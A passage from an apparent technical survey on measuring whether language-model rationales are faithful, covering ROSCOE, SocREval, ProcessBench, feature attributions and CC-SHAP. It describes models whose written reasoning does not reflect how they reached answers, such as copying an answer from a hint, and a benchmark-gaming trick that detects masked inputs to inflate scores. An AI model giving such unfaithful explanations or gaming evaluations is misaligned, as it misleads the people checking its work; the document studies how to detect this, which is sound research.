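Three of the five maxima are for redundancy, and a redundant step doesn't necessarily weaken the argument. The SemEval maximum is for grammar, which has even less to do with whether a rationale supports its answer, and it is based on only six rationales.

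The DROP result may mostly reflect the length of the rationales. Prasad and colleagues note that fewer than 20% of the DROP rationales have more than one step. ROSCOE's repetition scores compare pairs of steps, so a single-step rationale presumably gets the top score, while a longer one has more chances to include a redundant step. A program that only counted steps might therefore also agree well with the human judges.

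The results for BARTScore, an older metric of how likely a language model is to produce the rationale from the source, are another reason for doubt. Its D for redundancy on DROP was −0.84, so it scored the redundant rationale higher in about 92% of pairs. If we reversed its scores, it would detect redundancy slightly better than ROSCOE's best score, although nobody designed it for this. The redundant rationales evidently differ from the others in some easily detected way.

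e-SNLI is the exception. There, Self-Consistency, which looks for contradictions between steps, ranked about 77% of pairs correctly for logic errors. The e-SNLI problems come from the Stanford corpus of photo captions, and NLI models learn from similar sentences. This may explain why a score based on an NLI model worked better there than on maths.

### Rare errors and common errors

Prasad and colleagues used the human labels for GSM8K and DROP to compare ReCEval with ROSCOE. On GSM8K, the highest values for each suite were as follows.

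| Human label | Rationales with the error | ROSCOE | ReCEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 2 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Redundancy | 13 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Arithmetic | 7 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Factuality | 56 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Hallucination | 8 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Logic | 57 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Commonsense | 58 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | – | 0.28 | 0.36 |

Logic errors are among the hardest to detect. ROSCOE's 0.22 and ReCEval's 0.25 correspond to ranking about 61% and 62% of pairs correctly, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Factuality, logic and commonsense errors each affect more than a quarter of the rationales, and no score in either suite exceeds 0.37 for any of them.

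Self-Consistency's D of 0.98 for repetition depends on only two repetitive rationales. Pairing each of them with the 198 others gives 396 pairs, and a D of 0.98 means that the score ranked 392 of them correctly. One more repetitive rationale with a middling score would lower D to about 0.65. Prasad and colleagues warn that these errors are too rare for the correlation to mean much. Self-Consistency isn't designed to find repetition anyway, since repeating a step doesn't create a contradiction.

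Of the ROSCOE scores, Perplexity-Chain had the strongest association with logic errors on GSM8K, but in the wrong direction (D = −0.35). It gives higher scores to text that is easier for GPT-2 to predict, and the rationales with logic errors were generally easier to predict than those without them.

ReCEval's advantage is small on these real errors, though it was large on invented claims in EntailmentBank. On DROP, it raised the value for overall quality from 0.20 to 0.22 and for logic errors from 0.10 to 0.16. Neither suite is designed to check arithmetic, and Prasad and colleagues suggest using a calculator for that.

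In a practical test of the scores, FLAN-T5-XXL wrote 20 rationales for each GSM8K problem, and each metric selected one. The selected rationale had the right answer 20.5% of the time with ReCEval and at most 19.0% with ROSCOE, compared with 17.3% when the model wrote only its most likely solution. Even a weak ranking can therefore be somewhat useful when there are many candidates.

### Why the published figures differ

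At least four figures are in circulation for ROSCOE's reference-free scores on the same 200 maths rationales, and each answers a different question:

- 0.98 is the value for repetition in the ReCEval paper, which prints results whether or not they are significant.
- 0.51 is the value in ROSCOE's own summary. It is the highest significant result for any error type, and it comes from redundancy.
- 0.28 is the value for overall quality in the ReCEval paper, which uses the fine-tuned embeddings.
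- 0.32 is also a value for overall quality. He, Zhang and Roth (2023), in *SocREval*, picked the best ROSCOE score regardless of the embeddings, and this one matches Repetition-Step with the off-the-shelf SimCSE model.

For the two logical-inference scores alone, ROSCOE's summary reports 0.35, while the ReCEval paper reports 0.98. The results hardly disagree, because Golovneva and colleagues excluded the repetition result, which wasn't significant, and the next highest value was 0.35, for factuality.

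The figure for overall quality is probably the most useful of the four to someone who wants one score for a rationale, but it is much lower than the 0.51 in ROSCOE's summary.

### What a reference adds

ROSCOE's scores agree with the annotators much better on GSM8K when the calculation includes a human-written solution. With the off-the-shelf SimCSE embeddings, the best values rise to 0.81 for overall quality, 0.90 for missing steps and 0.71 for logic errors.

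Much of this improvement may come from the answer, because the reference contains the right numbers and a rationale that ends with a wrong answer will tend to differ from it. Even ROUGE-L, which only measures how many words two texts share in the same order, had a D of 0.58 for logic errors when comparing the rationales with the references.

On e-SNLI, none of ROSCOE's reference-based scores had a significant positive correlation with logic errors. A single reference covers only one of several sound explanations.

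### Scores without a fixed scale

We can't tell from a good D which score is low enough to reject a rationale. Golovneva and colleagues found that the scores of damaged and undamaged rationales often separated well within one dataset, but typical scores differed between datasets. On EntailmentBank, an Info-Chain score of about 0.95 is a reasonable threshold for detecting repeated steps. On EQASC, the same threshold would reject almost every explanation, including the undamaged ones. The older metrics in the comparison had the same problem.

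A small invented example shows how D can hide this. Each dataset has one sound and one damaged rationale:

| | Sound | Damaged | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Dataset 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Both together | 0.97, 0.90 | 0.93, 0.80 | (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 |

The ranking is perfect within each dataset, but the sound rationale in dataset 2 scores lower than the damaged one in dataset 1, so no single threshold separates sound from damaged in both. Anyone using ROSCOE to accept or reject rationales therefore needs labelled examples from their own task to set the threshold.

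### ROSCOE in a product-classification system

In *ReScorer*, Mohta, de Silva and colleagues (2024) tested ROSCOE on a task at Amazon, deciding whether a product fits a written description, such as that of a cooking thermometer. The language model Claude-v1 wrote a reason for each decision. A reliable score for these reasons would help staff find decisions that need a human check.

Human annotators rated 2,962 reasons and considered only 52 bad, so the researchers created more bad examples by pairing products with the wrong reasons. For easy mismatches, they took the reason from any other example, usually one about a different type of product, and for hard mismatches, they took it from a different product in the same task.

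They compared four ways of scoring a reason. The first averaged the 14 ROSCOE scores, and the second used the single ROSCOE score that correlated best with the labels. In the third, a newer model, Claude-v2, rated the reason good or bad several times, and the score was the share of "good" ratings. The fourth was their own method, ReScorer, which uses logistic regression to learn a weight for each of the 14 ROSCOE scores from labelled examples. The table gives Somers' D on the test data.

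| Method | Human labels only | With easy mismatches | With hard mismatches | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE, average | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| ROSCOE, best single score | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Claude-v2 as judge | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| ReScorer | −0.11 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Random scores | −0.31 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The average of ROSCOE's 14 scores couldn't even detect reasons that described the wrong type of product. ReScorer detected nearly all of them using the same scores, so the scores contained information that a plain average lost.

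Some of the scores reward the wrong thing for this task. A good reason for rejecting a pack of glue sticks has to mention glue guns and glue sticks repeatedly, which lowers its repetition scores. Good reasons also quote product listings, which are badly written and lower their grammar scores.

The results on human labels alone are too noisy to rank the methods. The test set was a fifth of the data, so it had only about ten reasons that people had judged bad, and random scores happened to reach −0.31 on it. ReScorer's high overall figure mostly reflects mismatches that the researchers created. Both ReScorer and Claude-v2 did poorly on the hard mismatches, which require judging whether the reason fits the particular product.

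Mohta and colleagues report that ReScorer is 7% better than the language model and 59% better than ROSCOE. These percentages are absolute differences in D, which was 0.62 for ReScorer, 0.55 for the language model and 0.03 for ROSCOE. ReScorer's clearer advantage is its price. Scoring a million reasons cost about $225 with ROSCOE's models and about $2,000 with Claude-v2.

### Language models as judges

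Prompted language models have largely replaced embedding and NLI scores as judges of reasoning. In an early direct comparison, He and colleagues gave GPT-4 the human-labelled rationales from the ROSCOE study and asked it to rate their quality from 1 to 5. They left out SemEval because its labels weren't public.

SocREval tested a plain request for a score and three additions to it, named after parts of the Socratic method. One addition told GPT-4 to consider both the explanation and the answer, another to analyse the rationale before scoring it, and the third to solve the problem itself first. The final SocREval prompt combines all three. The table gives the correlation with the annotators' marks for overall quality.

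| Scorer | GSM8K | e-SNLI | DROP | Cosmos QA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reference-free ROSCOE score | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, solves the problem first | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4, analyses the rationale first | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| SocREval | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

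The comparison gives ROSCOE an advantage because the researchers chose its best score for each dataset after seeing the results. GPT-4 still did better on average, and SocREval did about as well on GSM8K without a reference as ROSCOE did with one. Rewording the prompt or changing its worked example made little difference to the average.

Having GPT-4 solve the problem first helped most on maths, probably because it exposed wrong answers. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 gave rationales with wrong answers higher marks than people did, and SocREval reduced this. The annotators' scale ran from "incomprehensible and wrong" to "clear and correct", so their marks reflect the answer as well as the argument. A judge that only compared answers would therefore agree with them to some extent, so 0.82 is an uncertain measure of how well GPT-4 detects rationales that don't support their answers.

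He et al. also note that GPT-4 may have seen these public datasets in training. It was judging rationales from weaker models, so the results don't show how well a model can judge its own.

### Finding the first faulty step

A single score for a whole rationale doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test in which the checker must identify the earliest faulty step in a maths solution or state that there is none. The test contains 3,400 solutions by 12 models to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. Errors include unwarranted assumptions and missing justifications as well as false calculations, so the test covers whether each step is supported as well as whether it is true.

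The test uses the earliest error because people could reasonably disagree about whether a later step that inherits it is also wrong.

At least three annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics looked for the first mistake in each solution, using a reference solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined. The researchers discarded a solution unless three annotators gave it the same label, which removed about 30% of solutions. Even among the faulty solutions kept from Omni-MATH, the hardest set, the first three annotators had agreed on only 48%.

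The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on faulty solutions, a, and the accuracy on correct solutions, b:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

F1, as used here, is low for a checker that approves everything. Ling and colleagues' ChatGPT checker approved nearly every rationale and had an accuracy of 51%, but its F1 would be only 8%.

Zheng and colleagues compared prompted language models with process reward models, which are models trained to score each step. These are some of their F1 scores, in percent:

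| Checker | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd (trained, automatic labels) | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B (trained) | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (trained, human labels) | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (prompted) | 10.9 | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (prompted, reasons first) | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
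| o1-mini (prompted, reasons first) | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The best checkers were models that reason at length before they answer. Prompting did not help a small model such as Llama 3.1 8B, which did far worse than trained models of about the same size.

The training labels also mattered. In Math-Shepherd's training data, a step's label depends on how often solutions that continue from it reach the right answer. On hard problems, faulty steps often lead to right answers, so many of these labels are wrong. The Qwen model was trained on human labels and scored much higher than Math-Shepherd on all four sets.

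Skywork's sharp fall may also be due to the choice of cut-off. It gives each step a number, and Zheng and colleagues used the cut-off that worked best on GSM8K for all four sets. That can't be the whole explanation, because models that needed no cut-off also got worse.

These scores date from December 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since. Researchers still use the test for trained verifiers. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that its training method improved on an ordinary supervised verifier by 9.2% and, on the competition problems in MATH, beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, another trained verifier, by 4.2%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was still the best overall, which the paper attributes to its much larger supply of step labels. A verifier trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels did very badly. Good step labels therefore remain important, at least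 for verifiers of this kind.

### What the annotators could judge

The annotators in the ROSCOE study saw only the source and the rationale, so they could judge the text but not how the model had reached its answer.

Much of this material comes from e-SNLI, DROP and Cosmos QA. He et al. class the rationales for these datasets as "predict-then-explain", which means that the explanation comes after the answer and has no influence on it. An annotator could still give such an explanation full marks for being clear and correct.

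The Amazon data is a more extreme case. People had already decided whether each product fitted the description, and the researchers gave Claude-v1 that decision along with the product details and asked for a reason. None of these reasons was how anyone had reached the decision. The annotators still gave 2,906 of the 2,962 reasons the highest mark.

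## How feature attributions are computed and tested

Feature attributions come from the model itself, so they can reveal influences on the answer that annotators can't see in the text. Researchers compute them for one output at a time, such as the probability of the answer "7". They can then compare each input word's score for the answer with its score for the rationale.

Below, f(x) is the model's output for input x. All the methods measure how the output depends on a word's presence, but they differ in what they replace the word with.

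### Occlusion and gradients

Occlusion removes one word at a time and records how far the output falls:

occlusion(i) = f(x) − f(x without word i)

If deleting the "5" from Mia's problem lowers the probability of "7" from 0.9 to 0.3, the "5" gets an attribution score of 0.6. Scoring every word in an n-word input this way takes n + 1 runs of the model.

Gradients are cheaper. A language model turns each word into an embedding, and the gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each number in it. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the number itself and adds up the results for the word:

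gradient × input(i) = Σ_d x_{i,d} × ∂f/∂x_{i,d}

One forward and one backward pass through the network give the slopes for every word. However, a slope describes only the effect of tiny changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the input gets no credit, even though moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. The same can happen when a model is nearly certain of its answer and small changes no longer affect the probability.

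Their alternative, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information. It averages the slope along the straight line from x′ to x and multiplies the average by the distance:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the line from 0 to 2 has a slope of 1 over its first half and 0 over its second. The average is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the full change in the output. This always works out, a property called completeness:

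Σᵢ IG(i) = f(x) − f(x′)

In practice, a program computes the slope at 20 to 300 points on the line, which usually brings the total within 5% of the right value. If it doesn't, the program can use more points.

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use all-zero embeddings as the baseline. No real word has an all-zero embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero.

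### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply them to the features of a model's input. Suppose we add the words one by one and record how much each changes the output when it arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

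φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S ranges over every set of words that excludes word i, and v(S) is the model's output when it receives only the words in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

For a worked example, take a model that judges whether the phrase "not bad" is positive. The probabilities are invented.

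| Words the model receives | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| "not" | 0.40 |
| "bad" | 0.10 |
| "not bad" | 0.70 |

There are two orders:

| Order | Change from "not" | Change from "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 |
| "bad", then "not" | 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 | 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.25 | −0.05 |

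The Shapley values add up to 0.20, the amount by which the whole phrase raises the probability. Occlusion measures only each word's effect when it is added last, so it gives "not" 0.60 and "bad" 0.30. These add up to 0.90, far more than the phrase's total effect. Occlusion also gives "bad" a positive value, while its Shapley value is negative.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. First, the attributions and the starting value add up to the model's output. Second, a missing feature gets an attribution of 0. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, that feature's attribution doesn't fall.

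The main obstacle is the number of model runs. The exact formula needs the output for every subset of the words, and a text of n words has 2ⁿ subsets. Mia's problem has 18 words and therefore 262,144 subsets, while a 100-word prompt has about 10³⁰. Programs estimate the values from a sample instead. One method averages the changes in output over random orders of the words. Each order takes about 18 runs for Mia's problem, so 200 orders take about 3,600. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs for a sample of subsets, which needs fewer runs for similar accuracy.

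### Why the methods disagree

Two methods can produce attributions that add up to the same total but divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f = min(x₁, x₂), where the output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 3). Integrated gradients follows the straight line between these points, where x₁ is always smaller, so it attributes the whole increase to x₁. Shapley values average over both orders of switching the inputs from their baseline values to their actual ones. In either order, the first switch changes nothing and the second raises the output to 1, so each input gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

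The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions. For Shapley values, the assumption that often matters most is how to represent a missing word. A program can replace it with a fixed substitute or average over texts that contain the remaining words. The two approaches give the same values only if words occur independently of each other, which they don't in ordinary language. The survey also cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

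### Testing an attribution by removing words

Since the methods disagree, researchers need a way to check them. The most common is to remove the words that an attribution ranks highest and see what happens. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, define two scores of this kind:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the selected words)

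sufficiency = f(x) − f(selected words only)

Here f is the probability of the class the model originally predicted. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model became less confident without the selected words, while low sufficiency is good because those words alone nearly preserve the predicted probability. DeYoung and colleagues call the selected words a "rationale", but the words are part of the input, not text the model wrote.

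To turn an attribution into a selection, they take the k highest-ranked words, where k is the average number that people highlighted in the same dataset. They also average the scores over selections of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. These averages for e-SNLI, the task about photo captions, include a baseline that ranks the words at random:

| Attribution method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
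|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradients | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME, which fits a linear model to the original model's outputs on many altered copies of the input, did best on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Attention weights, which a network uses to combine information from different words, did slightly better than random on comprehensiveness but clearly worse than random on sufficiency.

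### When either word is enough

The two scores can disagree completely. Suppose a film review contains the words "superb" and "moving", and the model gives it a 0.9 probability of being positive if at least one of them is present. With neither, the probability is 0.5. The other words have no effect.

| Selected words | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
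| "superb" and "moving" | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |

An explanation that names only "superb" has perfect sufficiency and zero comprehensiveness. It is a good explanation if we read it as naming a word that was enough for the prediction, but not if we read it as naming a word the prediction depended on. Occlusion gives both words 0 because removing either one alone doesn't change the prediction, while Shapley values give each of them 0.2.

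A hint in Mia's problem could have the same effect. If the model copies the 7 from the hint but would otherwise work it out by arithmetic, removing the hint changes nothing. Zero comprehensiveness therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the hint.

### Infidelity

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the ranking of the words. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) introduce in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, tests the numbers themselves. It treats an attribution φ as a prediction of how far the output will fall after a random change I to the input, and averages the squared error:

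infidelity = E_I [ ( I·φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )² ]

If the change removes a set of words, the predicted fall is the sum of their numbers. In the "not bad" example, removing "not" lowers the probability by 0.60, removing "bad" lowers it by 0.30, and removing both lowers it by 0.20. The result depends on which removals we test:

| Removals tested | Infidelity of occlusion (0.60, 0.30) | Infidelity of Shapley values (0.25, −0.05) |
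|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 0 | (0.35² + 0.35²)/2 ≈ 0.12 |
| "not", "bad" or both, equally often | (0² + 0² + 0.70²)/3 ≈ 0.16 | (0.35² + 0.35² + 0²)/3 ≈ 0.08 |

Occlusion scores best on the first test and Shapley values score best on the second. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that the attribution with the lowest infidelity depends on how the features are changed. It is the gradient when one feature at a time is changed by a tiny amount, occlusion when one feature at a time is removed, and the Shapley value when random subsets are removed with a particular weighting. Whoever chooses the changes can therefore decide in advance which method will score best.

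### Opposite rankings

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of these three criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Its example is a model with four features and an output of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Each attribution selects its two highest-ranked features, and infidelity is measured on single removals.

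| Attribution | Selected features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each criterion ranks a different attribution first. The top one exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity is 0. But features 1 and 2 on their own give an output of only 1, while features 2 and 3 give 7. The example is artificial, so it shows that reversals are possible, not how common they are. It doesn't rely on a strange model, though, since adding a feature never lowers the output.

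Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices:

- Which comparisons count. Comprehensiveness compares the input with one altered copy, while infidelity uses a whole distribution of changes.
- What response is favourable. Comprehensiveness rewards a large fall in the output, sufficiency rewards a small one, and infidelity rewards a fall of the predicted size.
- How to aggregate the results. Infidelity takes the mean squared error, but a criterion called faithfulness correlation uses the correlation between predicted and actual falls. Doubling every number in an attribution leaves the correlation unchanged but usually changes the infidelity.

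They argue that requiring an explanation to represent the model's behaviour accurately leaves these choices open. A list of words doesn't show whether the prediction depended on those words or whether they were enough for it, and which of these the list should mean depends on the explanation's purpose.

Their case study is the notice in which a US lender must state its "principal reasons" for denying credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley values, measured against an approved reference applicant. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this reference should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short. The bank's illustration used a much stronger applicant, at the 75th percentile of every feature.

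Knowing what an attribution is for doesn't always determine which method to use. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice that lists two reasons names the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named item. If that figure was a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it based on the notice. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work either. When either of two factors is enough to cause the penalty, correcting just one changes nothing, so both score zero, as with "superb" and "moving". Shanklin and colleagues leave open which method to use.

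### Are the metrics too unreliable to use?

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, reach a harsher conclusion, that current metrics aren't reliable enough for real use. They trained decision trees on synthetic images, because a tree's path from root to leaf shows exactly which pixels it used. An explanation built from that path should get a perfect score, but none of the four metrics they tested, including infidelity, gave it one. The best was off by about 30%.

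The test is less decisive than it looks. The path shows which pixels the tree used, but Miró-Nicolau and colleagues based each pixel's score on impurity, a quantity used to build the tree. Infidelity measures how well scores match the change in output when pixels change, and impurity-based scores don't have to match it. An explanation can therefore identify the right pixels and still have high infidelity. The experiment also used images, and metrics may behave differently on text.

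### Inputs unlike the training data

All these tests run the model on damaged inputs. If we keep only the numbers in Mia's problem, the model receives "3 4 5" and may well continue with 6. The sufficiency score would then be poor, even though the model needed exactly those numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection for images in 2017, noting that an output may fall because the network was not trained on anything like the altered picture.

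Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that, for a single trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the change in output. A model trained on inputs with replaced words would be a different model, and how it would behave is a separate question.

Another objection is that masking words makes attributions depend on more than what the model learned from data, which is what people expect them to reflect. Suppose a classifier has learned the sentiment of single words, and we test it by replacing a word with a special mask symbol. The symbol never appeared in the task's training data, so the classifier's output for it depends largely on the model's state before that training, the random seed and the training settings. Every attribution computed from that output depends on these factors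 too.

Under Goodhart's Law, a measure tends to fail once people optimise it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how easily this can happen with attribution metrics. Inputs with missing words look unusual, so a program can detect them and change the model's output only for those inputs. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention weights from 0.13 to 0.61 and that of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's task score stayed at 58.2.

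There are several ways to make the altered inputs less strange:

- **Better replacements.** Hase and colleagues compared five ways to remove a word, such as deleting it, inserting a mask symbol, or averaging over plausible substitutes. Some produced less unusual inputs than others, but the choice helped much less than training.
- **Training on reduced inputs.** They added a copy of each training example with only 5% to 50% of its words, chosen at random, and the same label. This made the models much more robust to missing words and cost an average of 0.7 points of accuracy on six datasets. However, the resulting attributions explain the newly trained model, so this can't help someone who wants to explain an existing one.
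- **Soft removal.** Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, erase part of each word's embedding. For sufficiency, a word with an attribution of 0.8 keeps each number in its embedding with a probability of 0.8. For comprehensiveness, it keeps each with a probability of 0.2.

Soft removal also uses every word's importance value, so two attributions that select the same words but weight them differently can get different scores. Zhao and Aletras measured each metric's diagnosticity, which is how often it ranked a real attribution above a random one. Soft removal raised the average from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. Both are still low, since random choice would score 0.5. They may partly reflect bad attributions, because the test assumes that a real attribution is more faithful than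 a random one.

Most language models learned to predict the next word from complete text, so masking part of their prompt produces an unfamiliar input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which instead learned by filling in masked words, so a prompt with a masked word resembles its training data. On average, its benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

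## Comparing what drives the answer with what drives the rationale

In variant C of the pens example, the model copies the 7 from a hint, and no score based only on the problem, the rationale and the answer can detect this. If half the rationales in a set described how the model reached its answer, and the other half accompanied answers copied as in variant C, no text-only metric could separate the two groups better than chance, however accurately it assessed arguments.

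Feature attributions might reveal the copying, because the hint should drive the answer while the 3, the 4 and the 5 drive the rationale. Several metrics test for this kind of mismatch by measuring attribution agreement, the similarity between the attributions for the answer and those for the rationale.

### Removing the important words

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) introduced a test called feature importance agreement in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*. They were concerned that a large model trained to imitate both human answers and human rationales might learn the two tasks separately. If the tasks are connected inside the model, input words that matter for one output should also matter for the other.

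They trained T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, to write an answer followed by a rationale. The questions came from e-SNLI and two versions of the commonsense dataset CoS-E. The test has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of each output token's score with respect to each input word, and add up the sizes of these gradients. Each input word gets one total for the answer's tokens and another for the rationale's tokens.
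2. Mask the 10%, 20% or 30% of input words with the highest totals for the answer, and train a new model on the masked data.
3. Check whether the new model's rationales are worse than those of a model trained with the same share of random words masked.
4. Repeat in the other direction, masking the words that matter most for the rationale and measuring the accuracy of the answers.

T5 passed in both directions on all three datasets. On CoS-E v1.0, masking the words that mattered for the rationale reduced answer accuracy more than random masking did, though less than masking the words that mattered for the answer. Masking the words that mattered for the answer also damaged the rationales more than random masking did.

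Majumder, Camburu and colleagues later reported in *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (2022) that their model RExC passed the same test. RExC computes its answer partly from its internal representation of the rationale, so we should expect some connection between the two.

However, the test is easy to pass. Wiegreffe and colleagues look for an effect "notably different from random" but don't define how large it has to be. Parcalabescu and Frank were surprised that T5 passed, and suggest that loose thresholds and poorly justified design choices may explain why. A random selection also includes many words like "and" and "the", so if a model took 70% of its answer from a hint and 30% from the numbers in the problem, masking the numbers would probably still affect the answer more than masking random words.

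Damage to the rationales is also awkward to measure. The metric, Rationale Quality (RQ), is how much a simulator's accuracy improves when it sees the rationale. Even without masking, T5's rationales lowered the simulator's accuracy, by 0.9 percentage points on e-SNLI and about 6 on both versions of CoS-E. As masking makes the rationales worse, RQ first falls, then rises towards zero once they are so bad that the simulator ignores them. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore treat a lower RQ as more damage before this turning point and a higher RQ as more damage after it.

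Retraining shows whether the masked words contain information that a new model needs, but the original model may have used different information.

### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank replaced the pass or fail with a number, called CC-SHAP. For each output token t, they estimate the Shapley value φ of every input token j. They then divide by the sum of the absolute values, so that tokens with large and small probabilities become comparable:

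r(j, t) = φ(j, t) / Σᵢ |φ(i, t)|

A negative ratio means that the input token made the output token less likely. For an output of T tokens, they average the ratios:

c(j) = (1/T) Σₜ r(j, t)

CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between two lists of averages, one for the answer and one for the rationale. It ranges from −1 to 1.

For variant C, take four parts of the prompt: the 3, the 4, the 5 and the hint. Suppose their Shapley values for the answer are 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.56. These add up to 0.80, so the ratios are (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7). Suppose also that the rationale's average ratios are (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1), because it mostly depends on the numbers. Then

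CC-SHAP = (0.03 + 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.07) / (√0.52 × √0.28) ≈ 0.42

If the hint had had little influence on the model's answer, the answer might also have had the ratios (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1), and the score would have been 1. CC-SHAP can therefore give the two cases different scores even though their texts are the same.

CC-SHAP doesn't require retraining, edited inputs or human labels, and it works for rationales written before or after the answer. But it needs the model's output probabilities and a lot of computation, about four minutes per example, even though it samples only 2p + 1 subsets of an input with p tokens. For 18 tokens, that is 37 of the 262,144 possible subsets.

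### Eleven models and five tasks

Parcalabescu and Frank compared CC-SHAP with existing faithfulness tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. Earlier studies had used different models and data, so nobody could tell whether the tests agreed.

The tests included counterfactual edits, the four tests by Lanham and colleagues, and a test called biasing features, which adds a suggested answer to the prompt. Biasing features counts a rationale as unfaithful if the suggestion changes the answer and the rationale doesn't mention it. Some of the results on e-SNLI are below, as the percentage of examples that each test classified as faithful.

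| Test | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 7B chat | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | 65% | 52% | 58% |
| Biasing features | 1% | 38% | 100% |
| Early answering | 53% | 27% | 0% |
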